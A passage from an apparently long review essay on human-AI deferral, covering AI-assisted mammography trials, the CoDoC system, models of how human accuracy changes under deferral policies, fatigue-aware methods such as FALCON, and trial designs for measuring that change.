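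Some of the extra cancers may not have needed to be found. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always progress, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance.

#### The deferral version is still a simulation

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged mammograms, which is the deferral policy proper. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer mammograms to read. (The saving in time would be smaller, because radiologists already read normal-tagged mammograms faster, in 39 seconds on average against 67. At the AI group's mix it comes to about 46%.)

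This calculation again makes the fixed-human assumption, because it uses radiologists' answers on the remaining mammograms from a period when they were reading all of them. About 6 in 1,000 women in the AI group had a detected cancer, compared with about 16 in 1,000 among the mammograms without a normal tag. Radiologists who read only those mammograms would see cancer two and a half times as often, which might make them readier to recall patients. They would also lose the quick, easy readings in between. The study can't show the effect of either change.

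### The Swedish randomised trial

PRAIM's main weakness is that radiologists chose when to use the AI. The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this by randomising 105,934 women. In the AI group, one radiologist read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one, and the AI also marked suspicious findings. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings with AI. Women in the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers (cancers diagnosed between screenings). ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a reduction,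 but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 (80.5%) with AI and 262 out of 355 (73.8%) without. If the AI group had had the control group's 93 interval cancers instead of its own 82, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from extra cancers found at screening, with no matching fall in interval cancers so far. These extra cancers could have been caught years early, or they could be ones that would never have caused harm.

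Even so, the trial is good evidence that radiologists working with AI, with less reading to do, need not lose accuracy. It measured the combined effect of the whole change, including the visible marks, the lighter workload and knowing that a mammogram was high risk. If some of these made radiologists worse, others more than made up for it. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial tested a reallocation of human effort, much like the one Raghu and colleagues proposed, and not a machine that decides alone. It used one AI system and one make of equipment, and the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

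A smaller eye-screening study also fits the optimistic pattern. According to HealthDay (2026), researchers first ran an AI for diabetic macular oedema on 603 patients without letting it affect their care, then tested it in a randomised trial with 276. The AI was no worse than standard practice and could reduce unnecessary referrals.

### Simulated and real arbitration

Several countries are considering replacing the second reader of each mammogram with AI. When the first reader and the AI disagree, human arbiters decide. Any simulation has to assume how the arbiters would decide, and that assumption largely determines the result.

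*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, from 2023, used the original arbiters' decision if there was one, and otherwise the original second reader's opinion. Under this rule, a cancer that neither original reader flagged counts as missed, however confident the AI is. The opposite rule, counting every cancer the AI flags as found, assumes that people would always have accepted those flags.

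Warren and colleagues had people arbitrate cases instead of guessing the outcome. They used the records of 45,602 women from two London screening centres to form two teams retrospectively: the original two readers, and the original first reader with Google's AI. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. They could see the AI's marks when the AI was part of the team. The researchers had more than three years of follow-up, so they could also count cancers that appeared later.

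| Cancers | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at that screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Diagnosed before the next screening (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |

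Before arbitration, the team with the AI flagged 9.7 percentage points more of the cancers than the team without it. After arbitration, the difference was 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. The AI's apparent ability to find cancers years early had almost disappeared, and the result was much closer to what the simulation predicted under its pessimistic rule than under its optimistic one.

The arbiters were only partly to blame for this. They overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer, but for 36 of the 84 whose cancer location was on record, the AI had marked the wrong place. They also rightly overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it flagged for recall, and specificity was slightly higher with the AI than without. If they had accepted the AI's recall for the 44 women whose cancer it had located (some with false marks elsewhere), sensitivity would have been about 55% instead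 of 49%. But the arbiters had no way to pick out those 44 from thousands of healthy women. About three quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram on file, which the AI couldn't use, and Warren and colleagues suggest that arbiters may have overruled the AI in some cases because they saw no change since the earlier mammogram.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, from the same month, simulated replacing the second reader with the same version of Google's AI at five screening services. It predicted 17.7% more cancers detected and 32% less reading time. With real arbiters, Warren and colleagues found about 2.5% more cancers and estimated 40% less reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. The prediction for reading time was therefore closer to the later result than the prediction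 for detection. The women and centres differed between the two studies, so arbitration may not explain the whole difference in detection.

The AI can also check cases after the humans have finished, though this saves no human work. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which two or three people decided each case without seeing the AI's opinion. If they chose not to recall a woman and the AI disagreed, senior readers looked again with the AI's marks visible. Old records should be a good guide to the first stage of such a system, because little has changed for the people in it. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) reports that a live rollout of a similar process found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women.

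### CoDoC

CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, is probably the best-known medical application of learning to defer. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which is designed to work with any existing diagnostic AI using only the AI's score $z$. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023.

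The AI reports disease if $z$ is above a threshold $\theta$. Let $H$ be the clinician's answer and $Y$ the truth, with 1 for disease, and let $\lambda$ be the weight on sensitivity relative to specificity. For a score below $\theta$, deferring is worthwhile when

$$\lambda\, p(z, H=1 \mid Y=1) \;>\; (1-\lambda)\, p(z, H=1 \mid Y=0).$$

The left side is what the team gains when the clinician catches a disease the AI would have missed, and the right side is what it loses when the clinician raises a false alarm. A similar comparison applies above $\theta$. CoDoC estimates these quantities from past cases and smooths the estimates so that a few chance results don't determine its boundaries.

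On British mammograms, deferring to the usual double reading cut false positives by 25% with no loss of detection and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved on the AI alone for three of five commercial systems. For the other two, even a version allowed to train on the test data gained almost nothing, because the AI was so much better than the radiologists. An offline result like this remains useful unless people later become much more accurate than their records show.

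All of these figures use clinicians' logged answers for $H$. If clinicians miss more disease once they see only deferred cases, the left side of the inequality shrinks, and CoDoC keeps sending them cases that the machine should handle. Dvijotham and colleagues checked whether the gains extended to British readers whose decisions hadn't been used in training, and results improved for every reader. This shows that the method works for different people, but all of them were still working as they had before automation. In one British configuration, people would read only about 15 of every 100 mammograms, under conditions very different from those in which the answers were logged.

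Dvijotham and colleagues say that clinicians and AI read independently in their evaluation of CoDoC, and that measuring the effect of interaction would require prospective studies. No such study of CoDoC seems to have appeared in the three years since the journal version.

### Experiments on human-AI teams

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were mainly on decision tasks, and teams did better at creating content. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was more accurate.

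Almost all of the experiments in the analysis gave people advice on every case, so they provide little evidence about dividing cases between people and machines. The analysis is therefore weaker evidence that complementarity is rare than some citations of it suggest. The models are also several generations old. As models improve, AI alone should outperform people alone on more tasks. For those tasks, the argument for sending work to people depends on identifying the cases where people still do better.

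In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues looked for gains from combining human answers with those of GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, on questions about facts, long documents and deception. The majority vote of people working without AI was right on 49.9% of the questions, and the model was right on 68.9%. Sending questions to people according to confidence raised accuracy from the model's 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones.

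The predicted gain was 0.4 points, so almost any fall in human accuracy would wipe it out. But in the same study, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% on the questions where the model was least confident, when people saw its two most likely answers with explanations. Their unaided accuracy therefore understated their accuracy with help by about ten points. This made little difference to the team's accuracy, because the model alone scored 37.7% on those questions. People improved mostly by adopting its correct suggestions and did not improve significantly where it was wrong.

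Newer reviews of AI in screening don't establish how often predictions fail. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 systematic review, accepts both simulations and prospective studies from 2017 to January 2024. An average over both would mix predictions with the results meant to test them.

Better decisions may also make no measurable difference to patients. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that an advisory tool improved clinicians' decisions without significantly changing short-term patient outcomes. This problem is separate from a fall in human accuracy and could occur even if every forecast of accuracy were right.

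### How much of the gap comes from people

Predicted gains largely failed to appear in computer-aided mammography, in the courts and in London's arbitration study. In colonoscopy, they appeared in trials but not in several studies of routine use. The German and Swedish screening results were favourable, and the German result exceeded its forecast. So a shortfall is common, but the collection is small, and researchers are more likely to revisit a prediction that has become famous or controversial.

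Where there was a shortfall, it was large. Computer-aided detection was predicted to raise sensitivity by 16 points, but the actual change was somewhere between a small loss and a gain of about 4 points. In the arbitration study, 8.5 points of the predicted 9.7-point gain did not occur.

Only the arbitration study isolates the human contribution, because it compares results for the same women and the same AI output before and after people intervene. People's decisions account for all 8.5 points there, although many of those decisions were reasonable given what the arbiters could see. In mammography, results from the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without computer-aided detection suggest a loss of about six points, subject to the usual doubts about observational data. The court data show that people declined to follow a score, but not whether they judged risk less accurately than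 before. The colonoscopy studies can't distinguish changes in doctors' behaviour from changes in the mix of patients.

Sometimes the model causes the gap between predicted and actual gains. When Google's mammography AI ran at 12 British sites without affecting care, the data had shifted enough from the test set that its threshold needed recalibrating. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, mention that they once deployed a model to report toxic comments on a Reddit forum, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms. A before-and-after comparison of team accuracy would count both cases as failures of the forecast, even if everyone involved exactly matched their recorded accuracy.

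None of these deployments had a machine make the final decision on some cases and leave only the rest to people, so none provides a value of $\delta$ for deferral. A clinic whose model will clear 700 of 1,000 scans shouldn't cut its forecast by the seven eighths lost in the London study, because no arbiter will overrule those clearances. The German results also offer the clinic little reassurance, because radiologists there read every scan.

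## Models that let human accuracy depend on the deferral policy

The London arbitration study needed 22 readers and 8,732 cases to evaluate one way of combining people with an AI. A clinic choosing among dozens of thresholds and displays can't test each one on that scale. If the clinic had a model of how its radiologists' accuracy changes with the policy, it could estimate $\delta$ for policies that nobody has run. Economists have built one such model based on what people learn from the machine, and computer scientists have built others based on how people tire or change over time.

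### Accuracy as a function of what people see

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026, consider decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the chest X-ray experiment described earlier.) For each statement the machine produces a probability $x$ that it is true. The probabilities are calibrated, so 70% of the statements with $x = 0.7$ really are true. The model then needs one function:

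$$V(x) = P(\text{the human is right} \mid \text{the human sees } x).$$

The main assumption is that $V$ is the same under every policy. People can be biased or overconfident, and they can try less hard when the machine is confident, as long as their accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For example, people who see 70% must be equally accurate whether the machine's estimate is 70% for every statement or the designer has pooled statements at 50% and 90% and shows the average.

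The deferral rule follows directly. If the machine decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. It should therefore decide alone whenever

$$\max(x, 1-x) > V(x),$$

and otherwise a person should decide. In the experiment described below, people who saw 81% were right about 79% of the time, so the machine should keep those statements. People who saw 50% were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the machine, so those should go to people.

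A perfect reasoner would never do worse than someone who simply followed the machine, so $V(x)$ would never be below $\max(x, 1-x)$ and the machine would never need to decide alone. In this model, then, automation improves accuracy only because people make poor use of the machine's answer. (It also saves their time, which the rule ignores.)

The model also covers policies that hide the machine's answer. Under these policies, people know only what share of the statements they receive are true, and their accuracy is $V(\bar{x})$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average of $x$ over the deferred statements. If the machine classifies more of the probably true statements itself, $\bar{x}$ falls, people adjust their expectations, and their accuracy changes. Ordinary learning to defer does not account for this change.

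The assumption can fail when human and machine assessments overlap. Suppose half the statements are true, the machine classifies every one correctly with full confidence, and a person's assessments always match the machine's. The person is shown only the machine's average probability, 50%, but is right every time. If the machine instead gives every statement a 50% probability and the person has no information either, the average is the same, but the person is right half the time. No single value of $V(0.5)$ fits both cases. In the experiment the overlap was small, with correlations between human and machine assessments of 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The overlap is probably larger for a radiologist and an AI that use the same scan, so the method is likely to be less reliable in the clinic.

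### Predicted and measured accuracy in fact-checking

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements drawn from Wikipedia, 65.4% of them true. The machine was GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with no web access. In July 2024, 1,501 American participants recruited online each judged 30 statements with the machine's probability visible. They could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and were told after each statement whether it was true.

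People were right on 73.5% of the statements, and the machine alone would have been right on 73.3%. People did better than the machine when it gave a statement a 33% to 69% probability of being true, and worse outside that range. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when that probability was 100% than when it was 50%.

This effort crowd-out did limited damage here. In the second stage of the experiment, people who saw the machine's probability put in roughly a tenth less effort on average than people who didn't, but the quality of their own information barely changed. The clearest loss was on statements the machine rated as probably false, where people's own judgement was correct about 2.7 percentage points less often. More information from the machine still led to better decisions, so the best policy showed people the exact probability for every statement they received.

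Agarwal and colleagues used the first group's answers to predict accuracy under five policies. In September 2024, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each policy, in random order.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine if confident, otherwise people | The machine's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Machine if confident, otherwise people | Only the share that are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
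| People | The machine's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | A low, middle or high probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | Only the share that are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were very close for the first two rows, which are deferral policies. Under the first policy, the predicted gain over the machine alone was 1.8 points and the measured gain was 1.6. Team accuracy can understate an error in predicted human accuracy, because the machine decides many of the cases and its accuracy on those is known. People decided about 45% of the statements under this policy, so the team's error of 0.2 points corresponds to about 0.4 points for the people, with a margin of error of roughly a point.

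The model's prediction was less accurate when people decided everything without the machine's answer. Their accuracy was 1.6 points higher than predicted, probably because the statements the machine was confident about were also easier for people. This slightly violates the assumption that accuracy depends only on the probability people see.

The prediction error in the third row has a different cause. Both groups worked under that policy, so the prediction was the first group's accuracy. The second group was 1.2 points less accurate and slightly faster, perhaps because each person had more statements to judge. So $V$ may have shifted a little between two short online studies, which matters when deferral gains less than two points. Together, the five differences are larger than chance would usually produce ($p = 0.01$).

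### Comparison with the fixed-human estimate

The fourth policy allows a direct comparison between the model and the usual offline method, which estimates accuracy from the answers of people who worked without the machine. The policy divides statements into three groups and shows people only the average probability for each group, which is 24%, 57% or 81%. The offline method would predict accuracy of 61%, 64% and 74% in the three groups, while the model predicted 73%, 64% and 79%. Measured accuracy was 73% in the low group and 78% in the high group, so the offline estimates were too low by 12 and 4 points, while the model was within about one point.

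The second policy in the table sends people only the middle group of statements, where the two methods agree, so the fixed-human estimate would have been about as good as the model for that policy. The experiment is strong evidence against using unaided records to predict how people will do once they see a machine's answer, but much weaker evidence that deferral alone makes such records misleading when the answer is hidden.

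The methods differ more for a policy that Agarwal and colleagues analyse but did not test. An online platform would let the machine approve statements as true but require a person to decide before labelling any statement false. Under the best such policy, the machine approves every statement whose probability of being true is above 58%, and people judge the rest without seeing the probability. The fixed-human estimate of people's accuracy on the statements they judge is 61.2%, and the model's estimate is 65.3%.

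The unaided participants had read that 65.4% of all statements were true, which would have encouraged them to answer "true" when unsure. Under the one-sided policy, the machine has already removed most of the true statements. People who know this will answer "false" more often on the remaining statements, and they will be right more often. If the model is correct, $\delta$ is about −4 points, and the usual method underestimates the number of correct human answers by about four per 100 deferred statements.

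Whether people would improve depends on whether they learn how the mix has changed. The fact-checkers were told in their instructions what share of the statements were true, and they got feedback after every answer. In the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, people had neither, and unbalanced sets made them 8 to 11 points less accurate than predicted from the balanced group's answers. A platform that sends moderators an unusual mix of posts could probably avoid some of that loss of accuracy just by telling them what share of the queue is harmless.

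A similar mistake is possible when designing the display. Since people underweight the machine's answer, a designer might exaggerate it, showing 100% whenever the true estimate is at least 75%. If people kept responding to the displayed numbers as before, accuracy without automation would rise from 73.5% to 74.7%. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 73.3% once people learned what the numbers meant, slightly worse than with unaltered probabilities. A designer who relied on a trial that ended before people learned this could choose the wrong display.

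### Using V(x) with other people and newer models

The typical participant finished the first stage in 44 minutes, including training. An experiment that short can't show how $V$ changes over a long shift or after a year of automation. If people lost skill, $V$ would fall, and the loss would matter most in the middle of the range, because people still decide those cases.

$V$ may also differ between professions. The fact-checkers made poor use of the machine mainly because they overrated their own information. Correcting that would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the machine. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment instead gave their own evidence about the right weight and the AI's far too little. A clinic would therefore need to estimate $V$ from its own staff, and it can't use records made before they had a machine.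 If the clinic already displays calibrated scores and later learns the right answers, its ordinary records could be enough.

Once a designer knows $V$, they can estimate the effect of a better machine without running another experiment, because the only new information they need is how often that machine produces each probability. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, with web search. On a sample of 5,000 statements, Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy sent 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and the estimated gain over full automation fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would be 83.0%, which is 3.4 points lower than Sol's accuracy alone.

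The human margin, which is each gain divided by the share of statements deferred, was about 5 points with GPT-4o and is about 3 with Sol. A three-point fall in human accuracy would have removed just over half of the gain with GPT-4o but would remove all of it with Sol.

Even three points may be an overestimate. $V(0.5)$ is 62% because people with a search engine could often settle statements that GPT-4o, working from memory, could not. Statements that Sol is still uncertain about after searching the web are probably harder for people too, and some may not have a clear answer. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they found that the dataset's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

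### FALCON and the effect of workload

In the fact-checking model, a person's hundredth case is no different from their first. FALCON, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, makes accuracy depend on how many cases the person has already decided. If $n$ is that number, accuracy is

$$w(n) = \begin{cases} w_0 + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_0)\left(\dfrac{n}{n_1}\right)^2 & \text{if } n \le n_1, \\[2ex] w_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(n - n_2)}} & \text{if } n > n_1. \end{cases}$$

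The first line describes warm-up, when accuracy rises from $w_0$ to $w_{\text{peak}}$ over the first $n_1$ cases. The second describes fatigue, when accuracy falls towards $w_{\text{base}}$. Half of the fall has happened by case $n_2$, and $k$ determines how sudden the fall is.

With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, a person starts at 90%, reaches 100% after ten cases, drops to 85% after 75 and about 72% after 100, and levels off at 70%. Someone who decides all 200 cases averages 81%. Someone who decides only 60 averages 98%. An offline estimate based on people who did all the work would understate the accuracy of people with the shorter queue by 17 points. (If the log came from people with short queues and the new policy gave them long ones, it would overstate accuracy by as much.)

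Each deferral adds one to $n$ and so affects the person's accuracy on every later case. The deferral policy therefore can't treat cases separately. It may have to give the machine a case that the person would handle slightly better, to keep the person fresh for one where their advantage over the machine is larger.

FALCON learns such a policy by trial and error over many simulated sessions. The policy earns a reward for each correct answer, whether from the human or the machine, and must keep the share of deferred cases within a chosen range, such as 55% to 65% for coverage of about 40%. A penalty on deferring grows while the policy defers too often, and a second penalty pushes it to defer more when it defers too rarely. The simulated people have different fatigue curves so that the policy will also work for someone whose curve nobody has measured.

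Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on a new benchmark, FA-L2D, which pairs simulated people with four sets of images: everyday objects, photographs that convey emotions, mouse bone under a microscope, and slides of colon tissue. FALCON had the highest accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, on all four sets. It scored 74.0 on everyday objects, compared with 71.0 for the next best method, and led by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three sets.

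FALCON's lead was much larger when people tired quickly. When the methods trained on a known fatigue pattern for the object images, it led by 0.8 points with people whose accuracy barely changed, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. Many combinations of people and the machine also did better than the better of the two working alone when people tired, but none did when people's accuracy was nearly steady.

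These results show that a deferral policy can exploit fatigue if the fatigue follows the assumed curve, but they aren't evidence that real people tire this way. Zhang and colleagues also took a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which the share of cases that radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. They applied that curve to a simulated person classifying colon tissue, and FALCON again did best. The much larger mammography study described earlier found that experts became more accurate as a session went on, so even the direction of the effect can differ between studies of the same job.

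The simulated people also make errors at random, regardless of how hard the image is. This exaggerates the benefit of deferral, because real people tend to do worse on hard cases, which are often the ones the machine defers. In the 1,000-case example, people are right on 88% of all cases but only 82% of the 200 deferred ones. An evaluation that ignored difficulty would apply the 88% figure to the deferred cases and predict a gain over the machine alone of 3.6 percentage points instead of 2.4.

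FALCON also omits any load from monitoring. Cases that the machine handles leave $n$ unchanged, which is reasonable for a radiologist who never sees the scans the model clears. But this poorly describes a developer who has watched a coding agent for an hour before the first permission prompt appears, because FALCON treats that developer as completely fresh. The model includes no recovery within a session, so a person who has had two hours between cases counts as just as tired as one who has had two seconds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that harder cases should add more fatigue than easy ones, and that the method still needs testing in real deployments.

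### Tracking people whose accuracy drifts

Another approach tracks how accurate a person has been and adjusts deferral accordingly, without assuming that accuracy follows a particular curve. Mou and colleagues, who found large drops in accuracy among some CIFAR-10H annotators, propose a neural network with a memory. For each new case, the network receives the image and a record of whether the person was right the last time the system deferred to them, then decides whether to defer again.

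Mou and colleagues tested the network on simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. It beat a standard deferral method by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points. They chose the three from a group of annotators whose accuracy fell by more than ten points during a session, which included only 18 of 2,571. With a typical annotator, the network would have much less drift to exploit.

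They also replayed the three annotators' real answers in place of simulated ones. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last could be due to chance. This is better evidence than FALCON's because the answers reflect which images each person found difficult. But the annotators had labelled all 200 of their images, so we can't tell from the replay how they would have done if a policy had sent them only some.

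Feedback on whether people had been right contributed surprisingly little. Withholding all of it lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Most of the gain came from learning when in a session each person tended to do badly. That works in the simulation because accuracy there depends only on position in the sequence. After deployment, someone who receives one image in five will have labelled only eight by the time the system reaches the fortieth. If their accuracy depends on how much they have done, the system will predict fatigue too early. Feedback could correct this, but in a test where one person's accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points, it added only about 0.6 points to the system's accuracy.

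An experiment on chest X-rays shows how much the benefit depends on the amount of drift. Mou and colleagues took the pattern of good and bad hours from a study of trainee radiologists' reports over the working week, and scaled it to the range of accuracy seen in individual radiologists. The resulting drift was too small to change which cases the system should defer, so they amplified it until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%, and present the result as a stress test. Under those conditions their method clearly outperformed the standard one, scoring 0.84 against 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Since the drift had to be amplified to affect deferral, a clinic with ordinary tiredness might gain very little from changing its deferral policy hour by hour, although the offline estimate of the policy's value could still be wrong.

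Feedback is also hard to get in practice. The researchers tested delays of up to ten cases, while a clinic may wait years to learn that a radiologist missed a cancer. The system also gets data on a person's accuracy only when it defers to them. If it stops deferring because someone had a bad hour, it gets no data showing that they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending people an occasional case to check their accuracy.

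### Online methods and capacity limits

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of checking into the algorithm. The algorithm learns while it runs, with no training records, and the people available can change from case to case. For each case, it either answers or picks an available person. It then learns only whether that choice was right, not what anyone else would have said, so it sometimes has to choose at random. In the main version, it does this half the time for the first eight cases and a tenth of the time by the thousandth.

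Under some technical conditions, the algorithm's total shortfall against the best fixed policy after $T$ cases grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. This is slow because halving the bound on the average shortfall per case takes eight times as many cases.

That guarantee allows people's accuracy to change in almost any way, but crucially it requires the whole sequence of changes to be fixed in advance, so accuracy can't depend on what the algorithm does. Suppose a machine is right on 80% of cases, and people are right on 90% if they get no more than half of the cases but on 70% if they get them all. Deferring half gives a team accuracy of 85%. But if the algorithm has been deferring everything, people are at 70%, and a calculation that holds this fixed predicts only 75% for deferring half. The machine alone then looks best, at 80%. Once the algorithm defers less, people's accuracy recovers and deferring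 looks attractive again. The algorithm might settle near the right balance or keep swinging back and forth, and the guarantee doesn't rule out either.

The experiments don't test this, because the people in them are simulated too. In the main one, Dang and colleagues used 100,000 news articles on four topics and three simulated experts, each of whom knew two topics and guessed on the others. The experts' availability and the topics they knew changed over time, but sending an expert more articles never made them less accurate. The algorithm learned to send articles mostly to experts who were reliable on them at the time.

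Some methods deal with workload by limiting it. DeCCaF, which Alves, Leitão and colleagues proposed in 2024 for fraud detection, estimates each analyst's chance of error on each case. It then assigns cases to minimise expected harm without exceeding anyone's capacity, so an analyst who can review 100 cases is never sent 500. But within that limit, the estimated chance of error doesn't depend on workload, so it is the same whether a case is the analyst's first of the day or the last.

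A well-chosen limit can still make that assumption more reasonable. On the example fatigue curve, a person who decides at most 60 cases per session stays above 94% accuracy after the first few cases, so treating accuracy as constant does little harm. But choosing that limit requires knowing where accuracy begins to fall.

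## Trials and monitoring that measure human accuracy under the new regime

Finding where human accuracy begins to fall requires measuring it while people work under the new division of labour. That takes time and money, so a clinic should first work out how large a fall would matter.

### How far accuracy can fall before deferral stops paying

A tipping-point analysis uses the old records to calculate how far human accuracy would have to fall before deferral stopped being worthwhile. In the 1,000-case example, radiologists' accuracy would have to fall by 12 points, their whole margin over the machine, or by 8 if they have to beat the machine by at least four points to justify their salaries. Statisticians use the same method when patients drop out of a drug trial, calculating how badly the missing patients would have had to do to overturn the result.

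The clinic should also calculate the tipping point separately for easier and harder cases. In the earlier split of the 200 deferred scans, the machine was right on 78% of the easier half and 62% of the harder half, and the tipping points are 4 and 20 percentage points respectively.

Sampling error also makes the tipping point uncertain. If the human alone was right on 40 of the 200 scans and the machine alone on 16, the 95% confidence interval for the human's margin runs from about 5 to 19 percentage points. With 2,000 logged scans in the same proportions, it runs from about 10 to 14.

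A clinic can then state a plausible range for $\delta$ and report the gain as an interval:

$$d\,(M - \delta_{\max}) \;\le\; \text{gain} \;\le\; d\,(M - \delta_{\min}).$$

If human accuracy might rise by as much as 6 points or fall by as much as 9, the gain from deferral is between 0.6 and 3.6 points. If accuracy might fall by 15, the gain could be as low as −0.6 points, and the clinic can't tell whether deferral helps. The clinic has to use judgement to choose the range. Accuracy fell by 8 and 11 points in the galaxy experiment and rose by 3.5 in the camera-trap experiment, but most participants were online volunteers or paid workers doing unfamiliar tasks. A clinic with no evidence about its own radiologists should probably choose a wide range.

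### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases while staff work as usual without seeing its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures of the model's performance, and relatively few discussed how people would interact with it.

Silent trials can catch serious faults in the machine. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* describes a model that scored 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than guessing, when its developers first ran it silently. After they fixed the problems, it scored 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data.

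A silent trial of a deferral policy records the current deferral rate, the machine's current accuracy, and radiologists' current answers on the scans the policy would defer. These data make $M$ more reliable but provide no information about $\delta$, because the radiologists still read every scan.

Testing a machine alone can very poorly predict how accurate people will be when they use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, three older language models on their own identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of scenarios. Members of the public who used the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used any source they liked. Radiologists would presumably lose much less accuracy, since they know what information matters.

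The clinic can also use a silent trial to learn what mix of scans radiologists will receive, then ask a few of them to read a realistic queue in practice sessions. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* recommends that such reader studies report the number of readers, their experience, how researchers chose the cases, the reading order, and the gap between repeat readings. But people may concentrate differently in a practice session than at work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counted 608 indexed studies of the vigilance decrement, but only four real-world studies of whether it occurs at work.

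### Randomising people instead of cases

The direct way to measure $\delta$ is to put some people under the new regime and compare them with others under the old one. Many experiments on decision aids randomise cases rather than people. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), one American judge saw a risk score for about half of 1,891 cases. The researchers tested whether the share of cases with scores on one hearing date affected the judge's decisions on the next, and found no significant effect.

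That test could detect a carry-over from one date to the next, but not the effect of seeing a score in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* includes a model in which judges follow scores only after seeing them in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60%, an experiment that shows scores in half of cases will find no effect, although the same judges would follow every score after a full rollout.

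Randomising individual scans works even less well for deferral, because a radiologist can't have a short queue for half of their scans and a long one for the other half. The clinic has to randomise radiologists instead, or whole teams if colleagues share a queue and discuss cases.

In the control group, radiologists read every scan while the policy runs silently and marks the scans it would have deferred. Their accuracy on those scans minus the other group's accuracy on its deferred scans is $\delta$. Both groups need equally reliable ground-truth labels, and obtaining them is often the most expensive part of the trial. An expert panel can provide labels quickly, but only follow-up will reveal cancers that the panel also missed.

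A trial can also separate a first reaction from later adaptation. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects of giving people algorithmic advice. For deferral, these effects compare accuracy on the same kind of scan after different histories. The figures below are made up.

| Radiologist's history | Accuracy today |
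|---|---|
| Old regime throughout | 82% |
| Old regime until yesterday, new regime today | 85% |
| New regime throughout | 76% |
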